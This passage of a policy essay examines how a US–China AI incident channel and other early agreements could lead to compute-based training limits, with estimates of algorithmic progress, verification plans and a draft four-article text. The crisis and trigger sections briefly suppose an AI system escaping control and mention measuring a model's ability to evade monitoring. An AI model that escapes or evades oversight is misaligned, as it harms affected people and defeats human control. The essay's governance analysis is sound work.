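Harjani objects that the channel may achieve nothing. A more serious objection is that it could crowd out an agreement on limits, but the American government had shown no readiness to accept limits before the channel existed. The day before the White House announced it, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he named the Justice Department as America's guardrail. An executive order he signed in June creates a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to powerful models and expressly rules out mandatory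 licensing. A government that will not require its own companies to obtain permission is very unlikely to promise China that it will stop them. This looks close to deadlock in the game-theoretic sense.

Campaigners also kept asking for more after the September announcement. Amodei set out proposals for binding American legislation in November, and Guterres made his call the same month. At the Security Council in September, Amodei had recommended starting with small agreements, but he put systems for verifying commitments ahead of a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alerts and have announced nothing on verification.

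This could change if an American government became willing to accept limits. Officials could then cite the channel and the dialogue as reasons to wait, or use them to open talks within days. Events so far are consistent with either. The earlier record is also hard to interpret because the change of president in January 2025 interrupted the talks with China and probably contributed to the renaming of the safety institutes. Nobody can tell what the Bletchley process would have produced without that change.

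The channel was only ten weeks old at the start of December 2026. Trump and Xi expect to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, where they must also settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce. If they quarrel over trade and the AI dialogue stops, it will be hard to tell whether the two countries could have agreed on AI.

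## Writing early agreements so that limits can follow in time

In the earlier treaty cases, governments took between 2.5 and 33 years to get from an easy agreement to a harder one. AI changes a great deal even in two and a half years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale. The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Progress also seems to have sped up in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but Ho works at Epoch AI, so the two findings are not independent.

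Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That is a weak basis for a forecast, but delay causes problems for a limit on training even if superintelligence is many years away.

### Why a late limit has to be lower

Most proposed limits cap the computing power used in training, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. To estimate how quickly, Ho and colleagues compared Meta's Llama models that differed in training compute but not in method. Capability scores rose by about 0.168 points each time compute grew 2.7-fold. The best models also gained 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

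A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would then need 10^26/6³, or about 5 × 10^23, after three years. The table compares this sixfold yearly fall with an older estimate of threefold, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses. The last column gives the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform the required operations in three months, assuming that 16 of them take two years to perform 10^24 operations.

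| Delay before the limit | Operations needed, threefold a year | Operations needed, sixfold a year | Chips needed, sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 | 12,800 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2,130 |
| 2.5 years, as for ozone | 6.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 145 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 59 |
| 5.5 years, as for climate | 2.4 × 10^23 | 5.3 × 10^21 | 1 |

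Miotti proposes a ban on training above 10^24 operations, as do Scher and colleagues. At the sixfold rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fall below that limit after about 2.6 years. Chips are also getting cheaper, so a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of reaching a fixed capability by 99.8% in three years.

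These figures are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending mainly on which Llama family they use. They also assume that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones, because they lack the data to test this. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs much more. The bottom row of the table, where a single chip is enough, is therefore probably far too low.

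Some thresholds already look too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that set new performance records. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training, and calls it bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. Even so, the GCSP article's plan to give extra scrutiny to models above 10^26 to 10^27 operations would have missed most of a leading company's models that year.

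### Verification needs time too

If governments sign a cap now and work out the checks later, a country could secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) notes that some forms of AI governance depend on technologies that do not yet exist at scale, such as chips that report their location and activity.

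Suppose workable inspection tools are two years away. If governments wait for them, a cap on the same capability will have to be 36 times lower at the sixfold rate. If they adopt the cap now, a cheater could break it unnoticed for two years. Either way, a government that wants limits should start work on the tools immediately. This is a much better reason for early technical cooperation than the hope that it will build trust.

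The tools also have to cover enough chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring has to either start with a large amount of computing power or expand over time. Starting large is harder to negotiate. But if monitoring has to expand every year or two, negotiators will need to reopen the agreement each time unless the first text provides for the expansion.

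### Having a text ready for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, a London policy institute, think binding agreement on the most advanced AI is nearly impossible under present politics. A serious AI crisis could briefly change that. They want governments to prepare for such a crisis by drafting treaties, opening back-channels and giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies.

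Their best precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, to the Montreal Protocol. An American-led draft had been ready for years before governments were willing to adopt it. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments similarly acted through existing institutions, including central banks and the G20. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It led to reforms in Britain but very little international regulation, because no international body had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

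A ready draft could let states act before the chance passes. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which negotiators finished unusually quickly, still took twenty months, and public attention to an AI accident might fade sooner than that. But Wilkinson and colleagues would let states put off the questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until the text is about to enter into force. Those questions make a training limit a hard agreement, so a draft that left them blank would save much less time than the Kigali draft did.

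A crisis can also divide governments. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, when states argued over the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. They conclude that crises help most when the cause is clear and all major powers suffer equally. An AI accident could easily meet neither condition. If a Chinese system escaped and shut down American hospitals, many Americans would suspect an attack, and Congress would be more likely to demand retaliation than a joint treaty.

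The first serious crisis might also come too late, if it involved a system that nobody could regain control of. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best", and it would do harm if officials treated a future crisis as a reason to put off limits until then. But preparing a text takes little effort, and the text would be just as useful if a government changed its mind without a crisis, as the Soviet government did under Gorbachev.

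### Deadlines and expiry dates

Negotiators can also write the early agreement so that it leads to the next one. The simplest way is to include a dated mandate, which obliges the parties to open talks on a named subject by one date and produce a draft by another. This makes it harder for leaders to present the easy agreement as the final one. Negotiators met such deadlines on ozone and climate, but states missed the one they had set in Seoul for AI risk thresholds and faced no consequences. A mandate should therefore specify what happens if the parties miss the date. For example, they might have to publish the last terms each of them offered, so that voters could see who had refused what.

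A government that opposes limits may reject the whole agreement because of the mandate, and one rushing to meet a deadline may sign something its legislature has already ruled out, as the United States did at Kyoto. Also, if the mandate names a number of operations at the start of two years of talks, that number could be 36 times too high by the end. It is safer to name the capability the parties want to restrict and settle the number last.

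An expiry date ends an agreement unless the parties renew it. This guards against forums that continue without achieving anything and thresholds that nobody updates. But a party that expects an agreement to lapse soon has little future cooperation to lose by cheating. The parties might also fail to renew a useful agreement because of an unrelated quarrel. Expiry dates therefore suit discussion forums and technical thresholds much better than emergency lines, which governments need most when they are quarrelling.

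### Frameworks and parallel talks

If the early agreement is a framework convention, negotiators can add a limit in a later protocol without setting up the institutions and procedures again. The risk, as with the climate convention, is that states join the framework and then stay out of the protocols or accept only weak ones.

The most useful feature of a framework agreement on AI may be a way to change its numerical limits without a new treaty. The Montreal Protocol lets its parties adopt deeper cuts in the chemicals it already covers through a decision that binds every party without further ratification. The United States and China would each want a veto over such decisions, so a disagreement could leave an outdated training threshold in place for years. They could avoid this by having the threshold fall by a set factor each year, perhaps three, unless both governments agreed to change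 the schedule. If algorithms improved more slowly than the schedule assumed, though, the limit would cover models that nobody had meant to restrict, and the government with more to lose from this would object to the automatic reductions from the start.

Parallel talks save time more directly. Suppose inspection methods take two years to develop and the terms of a limit take a year and a half to negotiate. If states do these in sequence, they need three and a half years. At the sixfold annual rate, a capability that requires 10^26 operations today would by then require only about 1.9 × 10^23. Working on both at once would take two years, when the same capability would still require 2.8 × 10^24 operations, about 15 times as many, and be correspondingly easier to detect.

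The agreement could give the technical group its own budget, chair and calendar, much as the American and Soviet navies had their own annual review, so that the technical work can continue if the talks on limits break down. Even with parallel talks, an easy measure could still weaken support for a hard one, as seen in the carbon tax experiments.

### Records and tests that inspectors could use again

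An early agreement helps a later limit most directly if inspectors can reuse what it produces, such as common test methods and records of chips. Some companies have begun to develop suitable measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who would check these figures.

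A later agreement on pacing AI could use all three measurements, but some would be hard to share with a rival. How a company divides its computing power, for example, reveals what it is working on. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. Chip records are more promising because they reveal less about how a model works. A rival could still use them to target a cyberattack or a missile, so governments may prefer to share the chips' exact locations only with a small group of inspectors.

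How long the list stays useful depends heavily on the smallest cluster it includes. A list of clusters with more than 1,000 H100 chips would cover a three-month run at today's 10^26 level, but after about 17 months at the sixfold rate, an equally capable run could fit on a cluster too small to be listed. A lower cutoff would last longer but would also cover many universities and small companies that have nothing to do with the danger.

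### A costly step from both sides

An early agreement can also include one demanding step from which each government learns more about the other than it would from routine reports. For example, each could let the other choose one of its data centres at short notice and install equipment there that records how the chips are used.

Both governments would have to take the step at the same time, since neither wants to expose itself first. Deciding what counts as an equal step would be harder. The United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China, so if each side opened 10,000 chips to monitoring, China would expose five times as large a share of its capacity as the United States would. If each side opened 5%, the United States would have to let inspectors monitor five times as many chips as China would. If either government refused, even for honest reasons, that would also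 damage trust.

### Limits that begin at a measured level

Governments could agree now on duties that begin only when AI reaches a certain level. Regulators did something similar after the financial crisis by scoring the world's most important banks. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically comes under closer supervision and must meet a capital surcharge. Leaders may find such a duty easier to accept while it looks distant, and they don't have to find the political will again when it takes effect.

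But the parties need a measurement they can agree on and developers cannot easily get around. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Laboratories would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming the idea of shared measures but describing several drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

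Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it learns to solve problems and write code. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could create new safety risks. Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to building its successors.

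Combining measures makes a trigger harder to avoid but gives states more to argue about. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. In its filing for a sale of shares, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at the independent evaluator METR, read a METR report on Anthropic and concluded that the company had probably crossed it already. If people can disagree about whether one company has met its own definition, two rival governments with much less access to each other's laboratories will disagree more.

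The action a trigger requires should therefore depend on how reliable the measurement is. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting sudden accelerations on simulated data. Under realistic conditions, it detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm 38% of the time on average when nothing had changed. That is reliable enough to require negotiators to meet within 30 days, but no government would agree to halt its companies' training on such evidence.

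### Admitting the most willing states first

An agreement can add members in stages, as well as subjects. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom observe that many international organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to include. They argue that this can be a rational strategy, because admitting the states keenest on cooperation first can lead to deeper cooperation than starting with everyone.

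As a simplified example, suppose five states want to cut a pollutant by 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If all five write the treaty and each has a veto, they agree on 10%. If only the two states that want the deepest cuts write it, they agree on 40%. The third state would prefer 30%, but will join at 40% if membership brings benefits worth the extra effort. After joining, it cannot weaken the rule without the founders' consent.

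The European Community and the Montreal Protocol both fit this pattern. Later members of the Community had to accept rules the first six had already made, and the Protocol started with binding cuts and gained most of its members later. Neither case proves that the order made the agreement deep, because states that care strongly about a problem are more likely both to start early and to accept strict rules. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and fund also gave outsiders separate reasons to join.

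The strategy works less well when two rivals matter most. A limit that left out both the United States and China would cover at most about 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. A group led by the United States could cover most of it, but China would gain from staying out while the members slowed down. The founders of an AI agreement would need to offer something that outsiders could not get elsewhere, most obviously advanced chips. China might join to regain access to them if the United States were willing to ease its export controls for members.

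China would also have to accept rules that its rivals had written, and it has already founded an AI organisation of its own. Smaller groups may therefore be more useful for testing inspection methods than for setting the limits. For instance, Britain and Canada could test whether chip records can reveal a hidden training run, then publish the method for the United States and China to copy.

The two rivals could agree on a limit first and admit other countries later, which is attractive while they hold nearly all the computing power. But if 59 chips can do three years from now what takes 12,800 today, dozens of other countries would soon have enough chips to matter. A bilateral limit would then need a way to admit them almost from the beginning.

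### An incident channel with three more clauses

The September 2026 wording on a US–China incident channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, leaves almost all the details open. A version that also prepared the way for limits might read like this:

1. Each government keeps an office open at all hours. Within 24 hours of learning of it, the office reports any incident in which an AI system, without its operator's permission, enters computers in the other country or a service that the other country's companies use. The receiving office confirms receipt within one hour and need not comment.
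2. Each report gives the model's training compute, calculated by a method in an annex. Every six months, each government gives the other a list of its sites with more than 100 advanced AI chips.
3. Within 12 months of signature, a joint group tests ways to verify these lists. Within 18 months, it delivers a draft limit on training. If it does not, each government publishes the last terms it offered.
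4. Articles 2 and 3 and the regular dialogue end after three years unless both governments renew them. Article 1 continues.

Article 1 only fills in details that the September agreement left out. It would have required Washington to tell Beijing about the July attack on Hugging Face within a day, because Chinese companies publish their models there. It would not reveal a secret failure that stayed inside one country's laboratories.

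Article 2 requires the channel to produce records that could be used to set up a limit. At the sixfold rate, a cutoff of 100 chips would cover a three-month run at today's 10^26 level for about 2.7 years, so the agreement would expire under Article 4 at about the time the cutoff needed revising. A developer could spread a run over many smaller sites, so the joint group would have to compare the lists with records of chip sales and electricity use. The draft has no automatic trigger because the two governments do not yet have a measurement that both would trust.

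The current American government would probably object first to Article 3, the dated mandate. Whether to insist on it depends on how likely a refusal is. Suppose, as before, that a hotline is worth 3 units and a training limit 100, and that Article 3 raises the chance of a limit by one percentage point. The agreement is then worth 4 units with the article and 3 without it, so the article is worth including if the risk of losing the whole agreement over it is below 25%. Negotiators who thought the risk was higher could keep only the article's first sentence. The joint group would then test ways to verify the lists, and neither government would have to admit that it was considering a limit.
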